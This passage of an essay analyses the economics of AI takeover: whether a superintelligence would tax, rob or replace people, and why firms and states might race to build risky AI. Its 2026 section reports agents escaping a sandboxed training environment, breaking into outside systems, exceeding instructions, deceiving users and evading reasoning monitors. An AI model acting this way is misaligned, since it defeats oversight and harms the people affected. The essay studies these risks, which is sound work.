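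Thompson's next case is a single ruler nobody can escape. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that a secure autocrat has a stake in the country's output. People who expect to lose everything produce only what they need, so the ruler gets more in the long run by taxing them lightly enough that they still have a reason to work. The same inequality applies, but s is now low because people produce less, not because they have left.

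Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He warns against proposals to make AI safer by giving it short-sighted goals, because a powerful system that cared only about the present would have more reason to take everything at once. He also accepts that a superintelligent ruler might enslave people, giving them food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract from them. This may count as avoiding extinction, but it would still destroy humanity's long-term potential, which is the outcome Carlsmith estimated the probability of.

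In the worst of Thompson's cases, the system has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many rivals have weak claims to the same zinc. It then has no reason to hold back for the sake of future output. But people can refuse to produce more than they need to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. A system that wants more zinc then has to pay for it in advance. This idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

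The system pays in advance if β ≥ I/E, where E is what the purchased zinc is worth to it, I is what it gains by ignoring people and doing something else, and β is the discount factor for waiting until delivery. If the zinc is worth 50 and ignoring people is worth 40, β must be at least 0.8. If β is lower, the system leaves people alone and poor. Refusing to produce works if the system's aim is to get people's future output, but it offers no protection if the aim is to take the land they live on, because that land already exists and they cannot withhold it.

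Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the system, they cannot leave, and the system is impatient. He also assumes in each case that people make something the system cannot get more cheaply without them.

### Charging systems for the harm they do

Thompson's punishments come after a theft. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, propose charging AI systems for the harm their actions would cause, so that each system has to count harm to others as its own cost. They use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. Each participant reports how much it would gain or lose from every option, and the mechanism chooses the option with the highest total. Any participant whose presence changes the choice pays an amount equal to the others' net loss from that change.

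Suppose a paperclip system would gain $10 million from clearing a forest, and its neighbours would lose $8 million. Because the gain exceeds the loss, the system clears the forest and pays $8 million. It has no reason to exaggerate its gain. If clearing were worth $5 million to it and it claimed $10 million, it would pay $8 million and end up $3 million worse off. If it reports $5 million, the forest stays. The neighbours, if they take part as a single participant, then pay $5 million, because their participation deprives the system of that gain. The rule treats people's losses and a machine's gains in the same way.

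Prices like these can change behaviour a great deal. In one example from Ng and colleagues, two oil refineries each produce 100 million litres of fuel a day when pollution is free. When they are charged $190 for each unit of greenhouse gas, the more efficient refinery cuts its output to about 63 million litres and the other to about 51 million, and their combined emissions fall by about 90 per cent. In another experiment, learning programs bid for a limited number of pollution permits on behalf of the refineries. When both programs were rewarded for the refineries' joint profit, they learned to collude and drove the average permit price down to zero, even though their only way to communicate was to observe who held the permits.

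Ng and colleagues expect two forces to limit a paperclip system in such an economy. The reward for each additional paperclip falls, and other participants gain more from stopping production as it begins to threaten them. Eventually the mechanism stops production. Ng and colleagues say this requires participants to have roughly equal power. If one superintelligence dominates, production will stop only when that system chooses. The paperclip system must also submit to the mechanism, and a system powerful enough to resist law enforcement could also refuse to follow the auction's outcome.

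### What happens to places the system does not value

A system that nobody can charge or punish might still leave people alone if it had no interest in them. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) test this idea mathematically. Their model divides the universe into regions, and an agent allocates resources among them to reach the outcome it values most. In some regions, the agent can take a series of actions they call a "cheap lunch", which may need resources at first but returns them all and produces something extra. Solar panels are an example, since making them uses energy but they later generate more than that.

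They then prove that an agent's indifference to a region does not protect that region. If the agent can carry out a cheap lunch there without disturbing its best plan, at least one of its best plans includes doing so. If the extra resources would also let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without any outside resources, every best plan involves taking something from the region. This remains true if the agent cares slightly about the region, unless it cares more about the region's condition than about what the resources would achieve elsewhere.

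A toy universe illustrates the proof. Each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a cell, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent's own region contains four 0s, and people live in another region of four cells. Using only its own region, the agent can burn two cells and change the other two, leaving two 1s. If it burns all four of the people's cells instead, it can change all four of its own to 1s. Even if it valued a 1 in their region a quarter as much as one in its own, it would still burn all four of their cells.

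Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a superintelligence could use Earth's energy as well as the abundant energy elsewhere, which some critics say would lead it to ignore Earth. It would gain by taking resources from Earth whenever they yield more than it uses up in taking them, and each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, besides the energy stored in plants. They acknowledge that their proof assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, which no real system can do, and that their model does not deal well with rivals of similar power. In the model, the agent trades whenever trade brings in more than force, as it might if people were still strong enough to resist.

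The standard market model in economics leads to a similar result. In this model, everyone starts with a stock of goods and trades at prices that balance supply and demand. If one trader is a superintelligence that can kill the others and keep their goods before the market opens, killing them would give it everything. Trading could never give it more, so killing is at least as good for it as trading, and better unless trade would have given it all it wanted.

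That conclusion follows almost directly from the model's assumptions that killing costs nothing and nobody produces anything. If killing had a cost, the system would have to make the same calculation as in Gans's model, and it might stop early or never start. If people produced things, it would have Thompson's reason to keep them alive, because people it killed could no longer produce zinc. The disagreement would then depend on how much people's work is worth to a system that could use their land and energy for something else.

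### Whether people are worth what they use

Thompson expects people's work to remain useful even to a system that does everything better than they do. The system might have more valuable uses for its time, such as designing machines for interstellar travel, so it would leave the zinc to people. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which economists credit to David Ricardo.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives an example with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns and makes them all itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes an extra 30 buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, both end up with the same food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both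 save time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both foods.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but points out that it only compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of removing the Sylvanians and using their land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the hay they ate, and people sent them to glue factories. Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people living there, but those people's labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

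The same reasoning applies to sunlight. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that share of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would not necessarily pay. To earn the money, someone would have to sell him something he wants and cannot buy more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, people would have to use their sunlight to produce something the system valued more than what it could produce with that light itself, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

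Human bodies need very little energy by comparison. Yudkowsky estimates that each needs about 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. A system could therefore keep people alive while giving up almost none of its energy, but it would need goals that gave it a reason to do so.

His objection is strongest for a system that can run mines, factories and power stations without human help. Until a system can do that, a miner's work may be worth far more to it than the miner's share of land and sunlight. Comparative advantage is therefore a better reason to expect trade before machines can do the same work than afterwards.

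It also changes the effect of patience in Thompson's single-ruler case. With the numbers used earlier, the ruler can tax people and get 40 a year, or take 100 at once and 10 a year after that. If it can also replace them, it can take the 100, spend 500 from its savings on machines that use the same land, and get 60 a year from the second year onwards.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing people | Value of taking everything | Value of replacing people |
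|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | −340 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 140 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | 5,540 |

An impatient ruler robs people, and a moderately patient one taxes them. Once the discount factor passes about 0.957, the ruler does best by replacing people with machines, because it is willing to wait for the machines to pay for themselves. If the machines yielded less than 40 a year, it would keep taxing people however patient it was. The original owner's budget doesn't affect this choice, because the ruler buys the machines with what it has already taken.

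## Why a firm might build at a loss or at high risk

The last premise of the argument from cost is that profit guides everyone who could build a superintelligence that takes people's land and sunlight. This is most plausible for private firms, but a firm that wants profit may still build a system that will probably lose money. The possible profit may be large enough to justify a small chance of success, or a rival may take the firm's customers if it does nothing. The firm's investors may bear the losses, while the system harms people who own no shares.

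### Long shots and other people's money

Suppose a system costs $10 billion to develop and has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a business worth $1 trillion and a 98 per cent chance of being worth nothing. Its expected value is 0.02 × $1,000 billion = $20 billion, twice its cost, even though the firm will probably lose its whole investment. A high failure rate therefore gives little support to the argument from cost, which requires the value of success multiplied by its probability to be less than the cost of development.

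Few people could stake $10 billion at these odds, so firms raise the money from many investors. This can lead to projects that lose money even on average. If the chance of success is only 0.5 per cent, the expected value is $5 billion and investors ought to refuse. But a founder who holds a tenth of the shares and has put in no money gains $100 billion if the project succeeds, and loses only time if it fails. The founder also needs to persuade only some investors. Nobody knows the true odds, and if estimates range from 0.1 to 3 per cent, the money will come from people near the top.

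Investors are still willing to fund AI developers. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI, which forecasts heavy cash losses until 2030, was raising money that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

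### What a firm loses by waiting

A firm may also build an unprofitable system because waiting would cost it more. Suppose two firms each earn $10 billion a year from chatbots, and a better system would cost $6 billion a year. If only one firm builds it, that firm attracts most of the customers and earns $18 billion before paying for the system, while the other earns $1 billion. If both build it, they share the market as before. The table gives one firm's yearly profit.

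| | Rival waits | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | $10bn | $1bn |
| Firm builds | $12bn | $4bn |

Each firm earns more by building, whatever its rival does, so both build and each earns $4 billion instead of $10 billion. Each system costs $6 billion and adds no revenue compared with last year. But the managers consider it a success, because they would have earned only $1 billion if they had waited while their rival built. The penalty for waiting is largest in markets with superstar economics.

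### Why investors might prefer the riskier project

The economist James Miller argues that a chance of catastrophe can even make it easier to raise money, in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, a chapter of the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*. He considers a firm trying to build an AGI, with three possible outcomes. The firm may fail, and its investors lose money. It may succeed and make them rich. Or the AGI may improve itself until it is as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, and in doing so destroy the value of money. Miller calls this last outcome a "foom", a word he takes from Yudkowsky. Money could lose its value because humans go extinct, because scarcity ends, or because a new ruler ignores existing property rights.

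An investor who is choosing between the firm's shares and a government bond does better with the shares if the firm gets rich and worse if it fails. After a foom, both are worthless, so the investor can leave that possibility out of the comparison. In an interview, MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, he compares this to betting that a huge asteroid will miss the Earth. A person should be willing to stake everything on a miss, because nobody will be around to collect if it hits. (MIRI is a research institute that works on AI risk.)

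Two hypothetical projects illustrate the effect on funding. A $100 share in either project pays $800 if that project succeeds and nothing if it fails, while $100 in bonds pays $105.

| | Careful project | Reckless project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of riches | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of ordinary failure | 90% | 40% |
| Chance that everyone dies | 0% | 50% |
| Chance of riches, if money keeps its value | 10% | 20% |
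| Average payout on a $100 share, if money keeps its value | $80 | $160 |

The careful project pays less than the bond, so nobody buys its shares. The reckless project is no more likely to succeed, but it replaces most of the ordinary failures with catastrophes, and a dead investor has no reason to wish he had bought bonds. If r is the chance of riches, f the chance of a foom and R the payout after success, the average payout in the worlds that matter to the investor is:

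average payout = R × r/(1 − f)

A higher f makes the share more attractive as long as r stays the same. Miller gives a more extreme example, in which one project has a 50 per cent chance of riches and a 50 per cent chance of failure, while another has a 1 per cent chance of each and a 98 per cent chance of a foom. Investors should find the two equally attractive, because in both, shares beat bonds in half of the cases where money keeps its value. He imagines a firm reaching odds like the second project's by writing thousands of self-improving programs in the hope that one of them makes money.

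A small risk has only a small effect. In the invented example, a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe raises the average payout from $80 to $80.81, and the share doesn't beat the bond until the chance reaches about 24 per cent. Miller's other point matters more at lower risks: investors deduct nothing for the catastrophe, so they prefer a lethal project to a safe one whenever the lethal one is even slightly cheaper.

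Miller argues that investors would fund something that could kill them because a small investor cannot change the odds. If she refuses to buy shares, someone else buys them at the same price and the research continues. She bears the risk either way, so she might as well share in the profit. In the MIRI interview, he imagines a mine that contains a precious metal and perhaps a monster that would destroy civilisation. The mine's promoter can truthfully tell a small investor that others will fund it if she doesn't, including many who don't believe in the monster.

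Some readers might object that with so much at stake, even a tiny influence on the outcome should matter to her. Miller replies that people who expect endless bliss from a benign superintelligence, himself included, still spend money on holidays and sweets that they could have spent on making one more likely.

His most surprising conclusion is that a firm that needs money has a reason to avoid safe methods of building an AGI. Suppose a firm that builds one can then either sell its services or let it improve itself without limit (a "foom"). Investors want a promise that the firm will sell the services, since a foom earns them nothing. If the firm has used a method that makes any foom benign, nobody will believe the promise, because everyone, including the investors, would prefer utopia to dividends. If a foom would kill everyone, the promise is easy to believe. Avoiding the safe method therefore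 helps the firm raise money, but it also makes an accidental foom more likely to be lethal. There is little sign of firms doing this in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic advertise their safeguards and still find investors.

Miller also argues, using a fable, that rivals push one another towards greater risk. Several people with identical magic books must each decide how powerful a genie to summon. A weak genie is useless and one that is too strong destroys the world, but nobody knows how strong is too strong. Suppose the safe limit is equally likely to be low or high, and the other people's genies destroy the world 90 per cent of the time if the limit is low and 10 per cent of the time if it is high. One owner's choice matters only if the world survives the others' genies, and in 90 per cent of those cases the limit is high. He should therefore summon a stronger genie than if he had the only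 book. The others reason in the same way, which increases the danger further.

Competition also makes success less valuable, since gold is worth less when several genies produce it. Miller finds that this could raise or lower the risk an owner takes. A smaller reward justifies less risk, but an owner is most likely to be the only winner when the limit is high, which favours a stronger genie.

### Hanson's objection

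Another economist, Robin Hanson, replies in the book that Miller's reasoning is sound but his assumptions are extreme and unlikely. Miller imagines one public company that develops an entire system in a single effort and succeeds so quickly that nobody else has time to react. Hanson later told MIRI that he instead expects an industry in which each firm competes to make a small part of the product and each innovation slightly improves what that part can do.

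The speed matters because Miller's investors ignore only outcomes in which money becomes worthless. If an AI system causes damage over several years, courts and stock markets will still be working, and the shares of the firm responsible will fall. Investors then have an ordinary financial reason to avoid dangerous projects.

Miller thinks there is a significant chance that an AGI could go from human-level to vastly greater intelligence within days, by testing improved copies of itself and letting each copy design the next. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, a review of Miller's later book, Hanson says he does not see how Miller's arguments would let a single human-level AI become more powerful than the rest of the world combined within weeks. Miller concedes that such a rapid increase in intelligence would break sharply with the history of technology, and that his analysis is worthless to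 anyone who thinks it unlikely enough.

The AI industry in 2026 looks more like Hanson's description. Several developers release improved models every few months, and outsiders have time to react to each. This is good evidence about progress so far, but it doesn't rule out a sudden change once AI systems do most of the research.

Hanson also expects private companies to undertake more ambitious and risky AI projects than public ones, and he cites a figure that controlling shareholders manage 83.2 per cent of private firms. Such an owner decides what the firm does, so she can't tell herself that her choice makes no difference. She would probably take into account the outcomes in which money is worthless and she is dead. Hanson suggests that people might therefore prefer private firms to do this research. Anthropic, by contrast, has now sold shares to the public, although its managers still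 choose its research.

### The bakery and the rest of the world

Miller's later essay, *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, relies much less on a sudden explosion. It discusses externalities, starting with a noisy bakery whose neighbours can bargain with the baker, perhaps for free bread, or move away. If the bakery's smoke covers the whole city, bargaining with every resident is impractical, but a city government can regulate it. Smoke that spreads around the world requires governments to cooperate, which they do badly, especially when the benefits come now and the harm later. AI risk has all these difficulties, and people also disagree about whether AI is harmful.

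The expected harm to other people can be much larger than the firm's expected profit. The $10 billion long shot described earlier has an expected profit of $10 billion. If it also had a 1 per cent chance of doing $50 trillion of harm to other people, the expected harm would be $500 billion, fifty times the profit. The firm would still go ahead, because it would correctly expect the project to be profitable for itself.

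Miller argues that competition could keep firms racing even if everyone involved knew they were pushing humanity towards extinction and would give up a lot of money to reduce the risk. In this argument, a researcher who resigns slows the work only by the difference between her ability and her replacement's. This probably underestimates the effect of resigning. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that industry leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. The resignation may not have caused the change, but a replacement starting work would be very unlikely to draw as much attention.

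### Reasons to hold back

Liability is one reason for even firms that ignore harm to strangers to be careful, since courts can order them to pay for damage. After reviewing its models' activity, OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Compensation for incidents on that scale could be expensive, and a firm that expects to pay it will spend more on prevention.

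Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. A firm with $100 billion in assets that faces a 1 per cent chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe has an expected bill of only $1 billion, which would still leave the long shot with an expected profit of $9 billion.

Customers can react faster than courts. A business that gives an agent access to its bank account and files will look for another supplier if the agent goes beyond its instructions. Anthropic relied heavily on two customers in 2025, so losing the trust of either would have hurt it. But concern for its reputation gives a firm much less reason to look for a hidden flaw that would appear only in a far more capable system.

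The owners also want to stay alive. A reader commenting on *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* accepts that one worker may gain nothing by leaving, but asks why a chief executive who fears for his survival would keep investing the company's money in more capable AI. A chief executive has much more control over the outcome than a shareholder does.

Rivals weaken even this motive. If a project has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and nobody else is running one, the founder adds 10 percentage points to her risk of death. If five rivals run similar projects with independent risks, the risk is already 41 per cent without her project, which raises it to 47 per cent. With twenty rivals, her project adds only about one percentage point. A founder who thinks she is more careful than the others may even believe that her competing makes the world safer.

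### Pauses and shelved models in 2026

Firms behaved in both ways during 2026. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Its position is like that of the firm in the profit table, which can wait without losing out only if its rival waits too.

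The pauses began in August, when OpenAI stopped some of its training and said its aim was safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability the company classes as critical. Anthropic also paused some training that month, after its own models had broken into outside systems.

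OpenAI paused again in September, when an agent got out of a training environment that should have had no internet access and reached an outside chatbot. It stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that the company spent a vast amount of computing power on agents that searched its systems for weaknesses and found some in almost every service still connected to the outside. OpenAI now trains these models without internet access.

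In late September the company also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more inclined to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

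The stated reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was safety, but the same faults would have made it a worse product. OpenAI told Bloomberg that the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in telling users what it had done, and a business customer would pay for a model that did both. The cancellation therefore fits Grace's expectation that buyers will avoid systems with unwelcome side effects.

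It didn't hold OpenAI back for long. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. He thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models become more capable. On this evidence, commercial caution can keep a firm from releasing a model that is clearly worse than its last one without making the firm improve safety as fast as capability.

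Some newer models may never go on sale. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that unreleased models were more capable and harder to control than earlier ones, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). One option under discussion was to keep future models inside the laboratories, though neither company has announced a general halt to releases. A developer might still run an unreleased model to speed up its own research, so a lack of customers alone would not get it switched off.

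On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. UA.News reports that no incident caused the delay and that smaller research projects are continuing. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. Anthropic has therefore accepted a commercial risk.

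Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10 per cent that day, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders will punish any firm that slows down. The rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, because the shares were recovering from a fall the week before and Reuters had reported that the company was about to make an announcement about encryption.

The companies gave safety as the reason for all of these pauses and cancellations, and none said that the next model would cost more than it earned. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safety requirements slow releases, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. In these accounts, money is a reason to keep building, the opposite of what the argument from cost implies.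 But the companies may have had other motives. A pause frees scarce chips for paying customers, and an executive who is raising money would be unlikely to say that the next model isn't worth its price.

Both companies also want their rivals to slow down. Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant less growth (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). But OpenAI does not know whether other developers apply comparable standards, and in November it asked for shared ones so that more careful firms would not fall behind. Amodei wants Congress to make such standards law.

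These requests may be sincere, but they also suit the companies' finances. In the profit table, two firms earn $10 billion each if both wait and $4 billion each if both build. Miller suggests in his later essay that governments could let AI firms collude to slow the race. He accepts that this would raise profits and reduce innovation, and might make the firms too powerful. Another reader points out that each firm would have a large incentive to break the agreement. In the table, a firm that secretly builds while its rival waits earns an extra $2 billion and leaves the rival with only $1 billion.

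## Why states and militaries might build without a profit

Governments can build powerful AI themselves or pay a firm to build it, and they don't need customers because taxes fund them. The premise that profit guides everyone able to build a superintelligence is therefore weakest for states. No court can punish a government for breaking an agreement to slow down, as a government can punish a firm.

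### What states want instead

A state may want a powerful AI to protect its networks, break into an enemy's, or deter an attack. It may also want the prestige of building one first, or fear what a rival would do with one. None of these benefits counts as revenue. Officials still have to decide whether more spending is worthwhile, but security has no market price, so a frightened government can value it very highly.

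Security also depends on what rivals have. Suppose two states each run a million AI agents to attack and defend computer networks. If one doubles its agents, it gains an advantage it considers well worth the cost. The other then doubles its own, which removes the advantage and leaves both paying twice as much. A hospital has enough optimisation once its staff rota works, but neither state can tell how much is enough without knowing what the other will do next. The United States had about 31,000 nuclear warheads at its peak in 1967, far more than it needed to destroy any enemy.

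A programme that a state starts out of fear can continue after the reason for the fear has gone. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without having come close to a bomb, and the project tested its own two months later. The Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon, had more to do with prestige, and it had nothing to sell that could have covered its cost.

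### What a national project could buy

The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP at its peak, and NASA took about 0.8 per cent at the height of Apollo. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculate that the same shares would now come to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. OpenAI forecasts spending an average of $171 billion a year on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, which is more than the Manhattan Project's share would be today.

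Berg and Ho then estimate how much computing three years of spending at the Apollo level would buy. They set aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware and assume that each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing every year. The total is equivalent to about $780 billion of chips at 2025 prices. Combining this with a second estimate, based on Nvidia's sales, they conclude that an American project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. The run would use about 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and would come about two years earlier than the existing trend implies.

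Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Power connections tightly constrain private developers, but a government can loosen that constraint by law. The Defense Production Act lets American officials put their own orders ahead of everyone else's, and companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. Berg and Ho estimate that the power plants would cost about $8 billion, far less than the chips.

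They also find that a government could gain about a year just by pooling the computing power that American companies already own. This option has become more important since they wrote, because AI capital spending is now about four times the Apollo figure, by Epoch AI's estimate. A government that wanted the largest system might therefore do better to take over private data centres than to build its own.

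Berg and Ho do not predict that such a project will happen. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, might both prompt one and cut off its chip supply. Larger training runs also need preliminary experiments, which take time however much money is available.

Budgets rule out most countries at first. A country with an economy of $300 billion would have $2.4 billion a year to spend if it committed the same share of its economy as the United States did to Apollo. It couldn't afford a system that costs $10 billion a year to run. But if the cost of a fixed capability falls fivefold a year, then a year later an equally capable system would cost $2 billion a year to run, which the country could afford.

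### How racing teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of such a race. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model doesn't include money, and a team can get ahead only by taking fewer safety precautions.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

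Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε gains ε/µ in its chance of winning. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth e × s. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

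(e × s)/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise they choose less, in a Nash equilibrium where no team can do better by changing its own level alone.

The table applies the model's formulas to an invented case with µ = 2, where teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
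|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone knows every team's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in most cases, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. Lower enmity always makes the race safer. A larger µ also makes it safer, because cutting corners then has little effect on who wins. When µ is close to zero, the teams take no precautions at all.

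Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its caution depends on its lead. To overtake a leader that is ahead by Δ, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by at least Δ. The second team has no incentive to do this as long as the leader's safety is at most Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

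There are exceptions. When µ and enmity are both low, the race can be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own. When each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and they are less likely to win against more rivals. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

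Nobody can measure µ or e for real countries, so these percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out partial knowledge of rivals, enmity that varies between pairs of teams, and how the race unfolds, since it covers only the equilibrium. The model also excludes enmity above 1, which would describe a government that preferred a catastrophe to an enemy's victory. Unlike states, the teams in the model cannot withdraw, sabotage one another or sign a treaty.

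Later models fill some of these gaps. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. An unsafe team moves faster, but if others discover that it is unsafe, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. That penalty applies more to firms than to armies, which can use a secret weapon without needing customers to trust it.

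*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) complicates the finding about knowledge. It models two firms that face a common risk of disaster. In the model, a low risk can keep the firms racing for ever, while a high risk rules this out. The firms also find it harder to keep to a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden from each other. Rivals who don't know each other's capabilities may therefore be more careful when they have no agreement, but less able to keep to one they do have.

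*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that in a simplified race between human players, those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. The behaviour of the trailing players matches that of the weak teams in the 2013 model. However, the players had no country to protect, and a defence ministry may behave quite differently.

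### Why states might refrain

Militaries want weapons they can control, and a state that loses control of its own superintelligence may be the first to suffer. This is the best reason to think that governments would hold back even if they could easily afford to build one.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the reasons for joining a race to build superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. People who want the United States to race assume that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. But if both assumptions hold, a rival that is about to lose has a strong motive to attack before the system is finished. A race also leaves less time to work out how to control the system. And if the winner does keep control, a small group inside its government has enough power to threaten democracy at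 home.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would race even if it knew that its rival would refrain, whereas in a trust dilemma it would then refrain too. The table gives invented values for one state.

| | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State refrains | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 6 | 2 |

Racing alone is worth only 6 because the state might lose control of its system or provoke an attack. The state does better to refrain if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. But if its leaders believe that control is easy and an attack unlikely, they might value racing alone at 12. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, which turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore works only on governments that recognise the danger.

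In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states restrain one another through threats rather than trust. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, starting with spying and cyberattacks on the training run and ending, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back from making such a bid. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and have the United States make more of its own chips, so their strategy is compatible with a great deal of building.

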